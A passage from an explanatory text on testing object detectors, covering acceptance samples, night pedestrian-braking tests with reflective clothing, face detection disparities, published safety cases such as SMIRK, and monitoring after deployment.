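Since this method needs labelled data from the new site anyway, the firm could measure the miss rate there directly. Suppose the firm improves the detector's performance in the dark, and reweighting now gives a predicted miss rate of 2 percent in the hospital. The firm and the hospital agree on an *acceptance sample* of 208 people, which the detector passes if it misses at most five. A pass would show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent, provided the people are a random and independent sample.

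To get such a sample, the firm can pick frames at random over several weeks. If one frame in twenty shows a person, the firm needs about 4,200 frames. Labelling them at *Wake Vision*'s price for yes-or-no labels would cost about $420, plus the cost of drawing boxes around the people. The firm can also use the roughly 4,000 empty frames to measure how often the detector raises false alarms in the hospital.

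The same sample tests whether the buildings are similar. At a miss rate of 2 percent, the firm should expect about four misses. If it finds 15, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and at least one of the two conditions has probably failed. The firm can look at the 15 images. If nine of them show people in wheelchairs, it has found a slice missing from the test set.

With a sample of this size, a detector with a true miss rate of 2 percent would still fail the acceptance test about one time in four. If one person in a hundred is on a stretcher, a sample of 208 people has a 12 percent chance of including none, so the firm should collect stretcher images separately. A sample taken in June also doesn't cover low winter sun, which is one reason to monitor the detector after release.

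Buyers could label less by choosing images more cleverly. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (Anirudh and Turaga, 2014) describes a system that lets a buyer try a pedestrian detector on their own pictures. To estimate precision, the buyer checks 5 to 10 percent of the detector's boxes, which an algorithm picks for their variety. To estimate misses, the system cuts the rest of each picture into patches and blends them in pairs, and the buyer looks through the blended patches until two of them show a pedestrian. If that takes T blended patches, the estimated share of single patches with a pedestrian is 1 − √(1 − 2/T), or about 2 percent when T is 50.

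The estimates were close to the results of full labelling for good detectors on simple scenes. In crowded streets, the system underestimated the number of misses, and for a poor detector it severely underestimated precision. Stopping after two pedestrians also makes the estimate noisy. A plain random sample is better for an acceptance test because the firm can calculate how far the result might be from the truth.

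A large model could draw the boxes in place of a human labeller. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) found that such labels generally match human ones more closely for common objects than for rare ones. They are therefore least dependable for stretchers and wheelchairs, the objects the hospital test is meant to cover.

A pass in one hospital is also evidence from only one site. If the firm picks ten hospitals at random and the detector passes in all ten, the upper 95 percent bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is still 26 percent, however many people the firm filmed in each. The yes-or-no labels cost a few hundred dollars, so it makes more sense to take a sample in every hospital that buys the system than to rely on the first ten.

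## Pedestrian and face detectors that passed one test and failed another

A hospital differs from an office in dozens of ways, so if the detector does worse there, the firm may struggle to find out why. Tests that change only one or two conditions are easier to interpret. Motoring organisations have run several such tests on cars with automatic emergency braking, which stops the car for a person in the road if the driver doesn't. Researchers have run similar tests on face detectors.

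### Six cars and a change of clothes

In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC published night tests of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The testers first drove each car towards an adult or child dummy without reflective clothing to find the highest speed at which the car still avoided a collision. They then used that speed for the tests with reflective clothing.

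All six cars avoided an adult in an ordinary warning vest. When the adult wore the standard reflective workwear of road builders, police and rescue crews, almost all the cars reacted much too late or not at all. Every car recognised a child in dark clothes, but almost all failed when the child wore reflective clothing and a school backpack. Only the Mercedes recognised the child in reflective clothing running out from behind a parked car. But with the adult in workwear, even the Mercedes warned too late or braked too little to avoid the collision, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*, an Austrian news report.

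ADAC's choice of speed makes the test very sensitive to delays in braking, because a car at its limit can only just stop in time. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes at 9 metres per second squared and stops just short of the dummy. If it starts braking a fifth of a second later, it hits the dummy at about 23 km/h. So a small delay could cause a collision in this test, and the car might still have stopped in time from a lower speed. ADAC's press release gives neither the speeds nor the number of runs, so readers can't tell how much slower the cars would have had to go to avoid a collision.

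The limit could also have been luck, if a car avoided the dummy once at a speed where it would usually hit it. The result with the vest makes this unlikely. If each car had a 70 percent chance of repeating its success, the chance that all six would avoid the adult in the vest would be only 12 percent.

ADAC's experts suspect that workwear caused problems and a vest did not because of reflective strips close to the ground, such as those on work trousers, according to dpa-AFX's *Stichprobe* (2026), a German news agency report. This would fit the results, since a vest has no strips on the legs. But the child's clothing and backpack changed together, and a backpack also alters the outline of the body, so the test can't separate their effects.

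### Clothing and street lighting together

A January 2025 study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), had already given carmakers reason to test reflective clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that rates cars for safety, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore one of four outfits: black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. IIHS also varied the lighting at the crossing from none to 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends.

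The table shows how much each car slowed on average with its headlights on low beam, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). An average below 100 percent means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

| Clothing | Road lighting | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black | 10 lux | 9% | 31% | 100% |
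| Black | 20 lux | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | None | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| White | 10 lux | 95% | 33% | 100% |
| White | 20 lux | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | None | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 10 lux | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 20 lux | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 10 lux | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Reflective strips | 20 lux | 0% | 0% | 100% |

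The Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of its 55 runs and the Mazda in 88 percent of its 59. The Subaru hit it in one of its 53 runs. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with strips on its limbs, under any lighting. These strips make a walking person easier for human drivers to recognise, because they trace the movement of the arms and legs. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' systems may have detected separate pieces instead of one human shape.

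The Honda also failed to respond to the dummy that wore a reflective jacket and had no strips on its legs. Strips near the ground therefore can't explain all of these failures, even if they explain the ones ADAC found.

Testing one change at a time would have given a misleading picture of the Mazda. Its average was 30 percent with black clothes on an unlit road. Raising the lighting to 20 lux increased that to 84 percent, and changing the clothes to white instead increased it to 38 percent, but with both changes the average was 32 percent. The Honda didn't slow for any of the four outfits on an unlit road, so a clothing test run only there would have found that clothing made no difference. These results are reasons to test pairs of conditions, and to check that a detector can succeed at the starting point before changing anything.

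Most of the averages in the table are based on only about four runs, because Kidd and Spivey stopped early when a car's behaviour was clear, so the Honda's drop from 95 to 62 percent could be chance. The failures with the strips are less likely to be chance, because the Honda and the Mazda failed in every run that used them.

### Progress at night

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested four newer cars in 2025: a Honda Accord, a Toyota Camry, a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that at night, cars travelling at 25 mph avoided 60 percent of collisions with a crossing dummy in ordinary clothes. In AAA's 2019 tests, which followed similar procedures, the cars avoided none. The 60 percent is an average over four cars, so a buyer can't use it to predict how one of them will behave.

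AAA then dressed the dummy in the highest US class of high-visibility clothing. By day the cars avoided it 95 percent of the time. At night the results ranged from better avoidance than with ordinary clothes to no detection at all. The difference between day and night makes physical sense because reflective strips send light back towards its source. At night they shine brightly into a camera mounted close to the car's headlights, while in daylight they are much less conspicuous.

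Kidd and Spivey had used strips on black cloth and left open whether real workwear, with strips on fluorescent material, would cause the same problem. Results from AAA and ADAC show that it can, at least for some cars. ADAC still recommends reflective clothing, because the benefit of being visible to drivers far outweighs the risk that it will interfere with automatic braking.

The corridor firm should consider the same effect. Its office cameras have no lamps, so a reflective strip under a ceiling lamp looks like a pale band. If the hospital's cameras have infrared lamps beside the lens for night use, a paramedic's jacket could glare in every frame, and none of the office images would have shown it.

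### What the official tests include

Some of the cars in these studies had done well in official tests. Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars safety ratings, named the Mercedes CLA its best performer of 2025 and listed the Tesla Model Y among the other top performers. According to the motoring magazine Autotouring, the CLA scored 93 percent for protecting pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, though that category covers features such as the active bonnet as well as braking.

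Euro NCAP tests braking for pedestrians at night, and in 2026 it greatly widened the range of situations it tests. However, *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, a Czech report by Auto.cz on ADAC's study, points out that the standard tests don't yet vary the pedestrian's clothing. The legal requirements don't cover clothing either. Since July 2026, every newly registered car in the EU has needed emergency braking that detects pedestrians, but dpa-AFX reports that the law doesn't require it to work in ADAC's scenarios.

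The United States has added pass-or-fail tests of driver assistance to its car rating programme. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle* that later-release 2026 versions of the Model Y were the first to pass. Other cars had not necessarily failed. The Brake Report explains that the agency had postponed full use of the tests from the 2026 to the 2027 model year after carmakers asked for more time. A separate US rule will require new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians, but the government has delayed it from 2029 to 2031.

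A Model Y passed the US tests, but a Model Y in Germany was one of the five cars that ADAC found could not cope with the child in reflective clothing. These results don't contradict each other, since the situations differed and the two cars may have had different hardware or software. A buyer who takes the US pass to mean that the car brakes for pedestrians in general is assuming much more than the test covered.

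Before the clothing study, the Subaru had earned IIHS's top night rating, "superior", and the Honda the next one, "advanced". The night rating drew on several scenarios, including lower speeds and high beams. The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. On an unlit road with the dummy in black, the Honda slowed by 40 percent with its high beams on and not at all with its low beams.

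Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design their systems too narrowly. Carmakers know the dummies' specifications in advance, so they can improve their scores without improving detection of people dressed differently, just as engineers can fit a detector to a test they have seen. Neither ADAC's nor IIHS's results prove that this happened. Reflective strips might be hard for cameras even in a system that nobody had tuned to the standard dummy, although the Subaru's results show that a car can handle them.

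### Finding the fault

All these studies tested whole cars on a track, so a collision doesn't prove that the detector missed the dummy. Glare may have erased the dummy's outline from the camera image before it reached the detector. The detector may have found the dummy but classified it as something other than a person. Later software may have discarded the detection because it flickered between frames, or the braking rule may have triggered too late.

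ADAC believes the software that classifies road users is more to blame than the sensors, and that carmakers could fix many cars with an update. But Auto.cz notes that ADAC didn't establish the cause for any individual car. Some of the six cars combine a camera with radar and others rely on a camera alone, so the problem isn't limited to one sensor setup.

A carmaker can narrow down the cause by saving the camera images and the detector's output during a track run. If the detector puts a confident "person" box around the dummy in every frame and the car still doesn't brake, the fault is in a later part of the system. If the boxes are missing, engineers can check whether the dummy is still recognisable as a person in those frames.

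A data unit test with a handful of images from the car's own camera, taken at night with the headlights on, would very probably catch a detector that misses most people in reflective workwear. But the same detector could easily pass a test made up of daytime photographs of road workers, as AAA's daytime results suggest.

The test would miss some faults in the software that uses the detector's output. Suppose the car brakes only after the detector has found a person in five frames in a row. A detector that finds people in 95 percent of frames would pass a test that allows a 5 percent miss rate, but if its misses are independent, it would find a person in all five frames only 77 percent of the time. A carmaker needs short video sequences to test for this, and track tests for the brakes.

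### Reasons to write the test

Crash statistics led IIHS to introduce a night test for pedestrian braking. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) found that cars with pedestrian braking had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but no fewer at night on roads without streetlights. Many cars did badly in the night test at first. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* describes some that barely slowed or didn't slow at all in several scenarios, with either low or high beams. IIHS says carmakers have been working on the problem in response to its ratings, which may account for part of the improvement AAA measured.

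Crash statistics are a poor way to discover the problem with reflective clothing. They can only show patterns in what police record, and crashes involving people in reflective workwear are probably too rare to show one quickly. A carmaker could instead have asked who has to stand in the road at night. Road workers, police officers and breakdown crews do, and they wear reflective clothing for that reason. A CV-HAZOP analysis should also lead to a test with reflective clothing, since it would combine an object's reflectance with the guide word "more".

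Two motoring clubs ran these tests, probably in part because roadside workers depend on the detectors. ADAC's release lists its own roadside patrol among the people who wear such workwear, and Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, mentions roadside assistance providers in its report on AAA's study. People who depend on a detector can often name conditions its developers left out.

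They won't name everything, so a planned search is still useful. Earlier in 2026, ADAC tested six cars in heavy rain and fog, and fog caused the most trouble. According to *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by the test-dummy supplier 4activeSystems, the club used a weather hall where testers can reproduce the same conditions for every car. A developer can apply the same principle to images by filming one scene several times and changing only the weather or people's clothes.

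### Faces

Face detection finds faces in an image, and face recognition then identifies whose they are. Many well-known bias studies are about recognition. Their error rates can leave out people whose faces the detector missed, because software can't compare a face it hasn't found.

In December 2009, a widely watched video showed an HP webcam tracking a white woman's face but not her Black colleague's. HP responded that the camera could have difficulty detecting contrast when too little light fell on the front of the face. If so, the failure depended on skin tone and lighting together, and a test set with dark-skinned people only in good light and light-skinned people in poor light would have missed it.

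Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had a similar experience with face-tracking software, which didn't register her face until she put on a white mask. In both cases, someone the product didn't work for found the problem by using it. The developers would probably have found it before release if they had tested the product on a few labelled pictures of dark-skinned colleagues in ordinary office light.

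Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) measured such differences in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*. They damaged photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. They ran academic detectors and commercial ones from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the original and damaged versions. Errors were generally more common in photographs of people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine, and in photographs taken in dim light.

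The datasets had no boxes around the faces, so the researchers compared the number of faces a detector reported before and after the damage. Like an invariance test, this comparison doesn't count faces that a detector misses in both versions, so the true gap between groups could be larger or smaller than the measured one. The comparison does show that a detector can treat two groups equally in clear photographs but unequally in blurred ones, which a developer who tests only clear photographs won't see.

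Masks can also make it hard to tell a detection failure from a recognition failure. In 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drew digital masks onto photographs and ran them through face recognition programs written before the pandemic. The programs made more matching errors and more often failed to process the face at all. In those cases, the program may have failed to find the face, or it may have found the face and rejected the image as unsuitable. Testing the detector alone on masked faces would distinguish the two. A developer could have justified such a test before 2020, because surgeons wore masks and so did many people in East Asia when they had a cold.

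The largest gap concerns newborn babies. In *Robust Neonatal Face Detection in Real-world Clinical Settings*, Hausmann, Salekin and colleagues (2022) report that an off-the-shelf detector was accurate on about 7 percent of babies' faces in images from a neonatal intensive care unit, compared with about 69 percent for a detector they trained on such images. The conditions in intensive care may matter more than the babies' age. Babies there often lie on their sides with tubes and tape across their faces, and an adult in that position might be hard to detect too. Whatever the cause, a hospital that wants to monitor newborns could have ruled out the off-the-shelf detector with ten labelled images from the ward.

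Most differences between groups of adults are likely to be much smaller, and small tests are bad at finding them. Suppose a face detector misses 2 percent of people in one group and 6 percent in another. If the test includes 100 people from each group and allows five misses per group, the detector would still pass for the second group 44 percent of the time. A developer needs about 380 people from each group to have an 80 percent chance of showing a difference that large at the usual 5 percent significance level.

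The corridor firm can't collect that many people for each group in each of its twelve tests, but it can pool the nine tests that contain people. That gives it 900 people if nobody appears in more than one test, which is enough to compare two groups of similar size, provided the firm films both in the same mix of situations. If most of the older people in its images are sitting at the far end and most of the younger ones are walking past the camera, the comparison will mainly measure the effect of distance.

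## Using test results in a decision to deploy

Even if the corridor firm has measured its detector's miss rate in several buildings and for several groups of people, it can't decide from those figures alone whether to release the lighting system, because its customers care whether the lights dim while somebody is there. Engineers connect the miss rate to that outcome by writing a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The detector's test score is one piece of that evidence.

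### From a system target to a permitted miss rate

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) outlines the reasoning for a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. Engineers decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and estimate how many it will encounter. Each sign appears in many frames, so they also consider how many detections the car needs to stop in time. In the example, the detector must find the sign in 95 percent of frames within 80 metres and may report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of frames. At ten frames a second, the limit on false reports would still allow almost six a minute, so it only makes sense if later software filters them out.

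Paterson and colleagues don't show the arithmetic behind these figures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a similar calculation for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign:

1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also looking out for signs. The target for minor failures is at most one per 1,000 flight hours.
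2. After allowing for faults elsewhere in the system, the detector and the software that confirms its reports may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.
3. Given the aircraft's speed, its brakes and the pilots' reaction time, the detector gets 12 images in which to find the sign. The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six.
4. The warning therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. If it misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of failure is the sum of C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k) for k from 7 to 12.
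5. This sum reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds down for safety and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which gives a failure chance of about 1 in 20,000.

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on how many detections the software needs to confirm a sign. Requiring seven instead of six would lower the permitted rate to about 8 percent of images, and requiring five would raise it to about 17 percent. Requiring fewer detections would also make the software more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there, but Pai leaves false alarms for later work.

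Pai also assumes that the camera works, that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign, that the images reach the detector intact, and that the mix of images stays stable over time. The system has no second sensor to compensate for the detector's errors. Pai acknowledges that the assumption that misses are independent is false, because successive images of one sign are so alike. Pai defends using this assumption to set the requirement but rules out using it to check whether the finished system meets that requirement.

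### Misses in successive frames

A detector can meet the 10 percent limit and still fail the system target of one failed warning in 5,000 approaches badly. Suppose 1 percent of signs are so faded that the detector never finds them, and it misses the others in 9.1 percent of images. Its overall miss rate is about 10 percent, but the warning fails for at least one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the target. To check the target directly, testers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to signs, with no failed warnings, by the rule of three.

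The corridor firm can run a similar check by replaying recorded footage through the detector and the lighting controller. If the lights never dim in 300 independent ten-minute clips with somebody present, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of such clips in which the lights would wrongly dim is about 1 percent.

Tracking can make up for scattered misses. A tracker links the boxes around one person across frames and keeps that person on record for a short time if a box disappears. The ten-minute delay on the lights also covers short gaps, but more crudely. Neither helps someone the detector never finds. A tracker can also prolong a false alarm by keeping a coat on record after the detector stops reporting it.

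The effect of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two. Suppose the camera misses 5 percent of people, a motion sensor misses 10 percent, and their misses are independent. If either sensor can keep the lights on, the system misses 0.5 percent of people. If both must detect someone to keep the lights on, it misses 14.5 percent. If the people the camera misses are all sitting still, the motion sensor will probably miss them too, so even a system that needs only one detection would still miss nearly 5 percent.

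### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, along with the system's code and data. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car.

A radar first detects objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, an *out-of-distribution check* tests whether the object resembles the training images, and a set of rules screens out impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes every stage, so the radar can prevent false braking but can't make the car brake for a pedestrian the camera misses.

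The stated conditions are deliberately narrow:

- The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and no other traffic.
- It is daytime, the weather is clear and the sun is overhead.
- At most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The data requirements follow from these conditions. The images must show pedestrians from all angles, at 10 to 100 metres and at every permitted speed, and some pedestrians must be only partly visible. Each labelled box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in either dimension. The team simulated 616 scenarios with each of eight human figures, plus 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification, which engineers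 from another company led.

The table shows the verification results as percentages of all images in the stated range, a few of which contain no pedestrian. The last row covers runs of five successive images.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution check |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the pedestrian in at least 93% of images, within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses the pedestrian in at most 7% of images, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
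| At most 0.1 false alarms per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of runs, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the requirement on false alarms, so SMIRK needs the check in order to meet it. But the check also rejects real pedestrians, and within 50 metres it raised misses from 165 to 2,927. The check makes the system fail the last requirement as written, although Borg and colleagues report a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3 percent of runs instead of 1 percent.

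The last row also shows that misses cluster. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 0.14 percent of pedestrians. If those misses were independent, about 0.002 percent of five-image runs would contain two or more, but the measured share was about 70 times higher.

Borg and colleagues also tested slices for distance, speed, partial visibility, gender and childhood. The detector alone missed 16 percent of pedestrians who were partly outside the frame and 6 percent of children, and almost all the children it missed were more than 80 metres away. Adding the check raised the miss rate for men from 0.08 to 3.8 percent, but for women only from 0.11 to 0.13 percent.

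Clothing is a likely cause that the slice's name does not mention. The only man in the verification images is a construction worker, whereas the three adults in the development images wore casual or business clothes, so the check may have rejected him because of what he was wearing. If so, a component meant to make the car safer caused it to overlook someone who often has to stand in the road, much like the people in workwear in ADAC's tests. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly, so a single wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for him at all.

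The tests of the whole system didn't expose this. SMIRK braked as soon as it could in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away, so the car couldn't stop in time even though the detector had worked. The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, which the team repeated with small random changes, and SMIRK passed all eight runs. Even if the check wrongly rejected him in 4 percent of runs, there would be a 72 percent chance of seeing no failure in eight.

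The simulated data also limit what the results can support. The verification set has 208,884 images but only three people. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly varies, and nothing appears on the road unless the team scripted it. Rejecting cubes and pyramids is weak evidence that SMIRK would ignore a road sign or a deer. Every pedestrian also has the same radar signature, so the tests can't show how the radar would perform with different people. Borg and colleagues limit their safety claim to SMIRK's stated conditions and haven't analysed systematically how it would carry over to a real vehicle.

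### Guarantees for separate situations

SMIRK's safety case covers one narrow set of conditions. For a system that operates in many conditions, *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) proposes a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain at night. The method counts the detector's successes and failures in each situation and estimates its recall as (successes + 1) / (observations + 2). It also calculates an uncertainty of 2 / (observations + 2), which shrinks as observations accumulate.

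Developers can update the counts with data from a detector running in shadow mode, before its output controls anything. If the system estimates an 80 percent chance that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then weights the situations by how often they occur to get an overall estimate.

Herd and colleagues tried this with a YOLOv12 detector on labelled driving images:

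| Situation | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The overall figure does not show the detector's failure in fog. Herd and colleagues suggest collecting more data in fog or restricting the detector's use there. If the 22 observations are independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for recall in fog runs from about 8 to 45 percent, so restricting use already looks justified. But several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, which would make the result less certain.

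CUBICS can't account for situations that nobody has defined or encountered. It also gives old evidence the same weight as new. Suppose the corridor detector misses 200 of 10,000 people over several years, then dust settles on the lens and the detector misses 100 of the next 500. The miss rate has risen from 2 to 20 percent, but the estimate from all the data is still below 3 percent. The firm would have to discount old results or examine recent ones separately.

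### Guidance on test evidence

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to putting it into the finished system. Paterson and colleagues describe what it requires of test evidence:

- Developers must derive the detector's requirements from system safety and justify the derivation.
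- The requirements must cover robustness to conditions such as fog and glare as well as performance.
- The people who collect and manage the verification data must work independently of those who develop the model.
- The verification data must be realistic but deliberately difficult.
- The test platform must be sufficiently like the one the product will use.

The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* also calls for evidence from every defined operating scenario. The corridor firm would still need a random sample to estimate its detector's miss rate in ordinary use.

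Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) offer *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* "as guidance only" and accept no responsibility for losses. AMLAS has no legal force, so a developer who follows every stage still has to satisfy whatever law applies to the product.

For road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, including risk from a model whose output isn't good enough. An early draft covered data quality and completeness, and design measures to control failures. The abstract of the final draft adds the evidence needed to support an argument that the whole system is safe.

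ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, not a full International Standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. As with other ISO documents, a manufacturer has to follow it only if a law, an authority or a contract requires it. It doesn't apply to corridor lights, although the firm could use its approach.

### Monitoring after release

A safety case depends on conditions that can change after release. The safety argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the UK defence laboratory Dstl include a monitor with three guards, for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In the corridor, average brightness at each hour could reveal new lamps or low sun. Blurred door frames could reveal dust or lost focus. A sudden change in the number or height of the boxes could mean someone has knocked the camera.

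Some events point more directly to a miss. If somebody presses the wall switch just after the lights dim, the detector has probably missed them. It has probably also missed someone if, a few seconds after dimming, it registers a person in the middle of the corridor who wasn't seen walking in, because people wave their arms to bring the lights back. If the building normally has two such events a week, eight or more would happen by chance in only about one week in 900, so the firm should investigate if it sees that many.

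A miss goes unnoticed if the person doesn't react. When the detector misses someone who keeps working in the dark, it records no box or confidence score, so the log looks the same as for an empty corridor. An out-of-distribution check like SMIRK's doesn't help, because it runs only after the detector has found something. SMIRK's developers first tried checking the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall and fog but couldn't pick out unfamiliar objects. The firm could run a whole-image check on every frame, but it would probably miss a small person against a familiar background.

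To estimate these silent misses, the firm has to label new random frames at regular intervals, as it would for an acceptance sample in a new building. It should also retest after any change to the model, confidence threshold, camera, image compression, lamps or floor. If a monitoring signal goes outside its usual range, the firm should find the cause before relying on the old result again.

### Networks that go straight from image to action

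In some systems, there is no separate detector, and a single network turns camera images directly into an action such as steering or braking. If the firm replaced its detector and controller with one network that sets the lamps' brightness, the firm would have no predicted boxes to compare with its labels.

The firm could keep the test images but would have to relabel them with the correct brightness. It would also need video clips instead of single frames, because the right brightness depends on whether anyone was present in the last ten minutes. These tests would more directly measure what customers care about. But if the lights dimmed on someone, the firm would find it harder to tell whether the network had failed to detect the person or had detected them and chosen the wrong brightness. Driving is harder to label because a car can often avoid a pedestrian safely by either braking or steering,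 and each choice changes the images that follow. Testers therefore need simulation or track tests in which the network's actions affect what happens next.

Developers can add an output to the network that reports people, and run the old detector tests on that output. A pass would show that the network contains enough information to find people, but not that it uses this information when it chooses an action. A separate detector that can override the network is easier to justify with component tests, as long as developers also test the override.

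### Two statements of the same result

Suppose the firm runs version 9 of its detector on a sealed random sample from the office. The detector misses 4 of 208 people and raises a false alarm in 8 of 4,000 empty frames. The table compares a statement the firm could defend with one that claims too much.

| | Supported statement | Overclaimed statement |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Version 9, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, missed 4 of 208 people and raised false alarms in 8 of 4,000 empty frames. | Our detector finds 98 percent of people. |
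| Bound | With 95 percent confidence, the miss rate is below 5 percent. With the same confidence, fewer than 0.4 percent of empty frames produce a false alarm. | Reliable performance is guaranteed. |
| Sample | We drew frames at random from footage recorded between 1 June and 23 August 2026. Our engineers had not used them for development. | We tested the detector on thousands of real images. |
| Conditions | Four office corridors, with our own ceiling camera, by day and under night lighting, with adults up to 15 metres away. | It works in offices, hospitals and similar buildings. |
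| Exclusions | The result does not cover low winter sun, wheelchair users or other buildings. We tested kneeling people only in staged scenes. The miss rate is per frame and does not show how often the lights will dim on someone. | None stated. |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, threshold, camera, lamps or floor. | None stated. |
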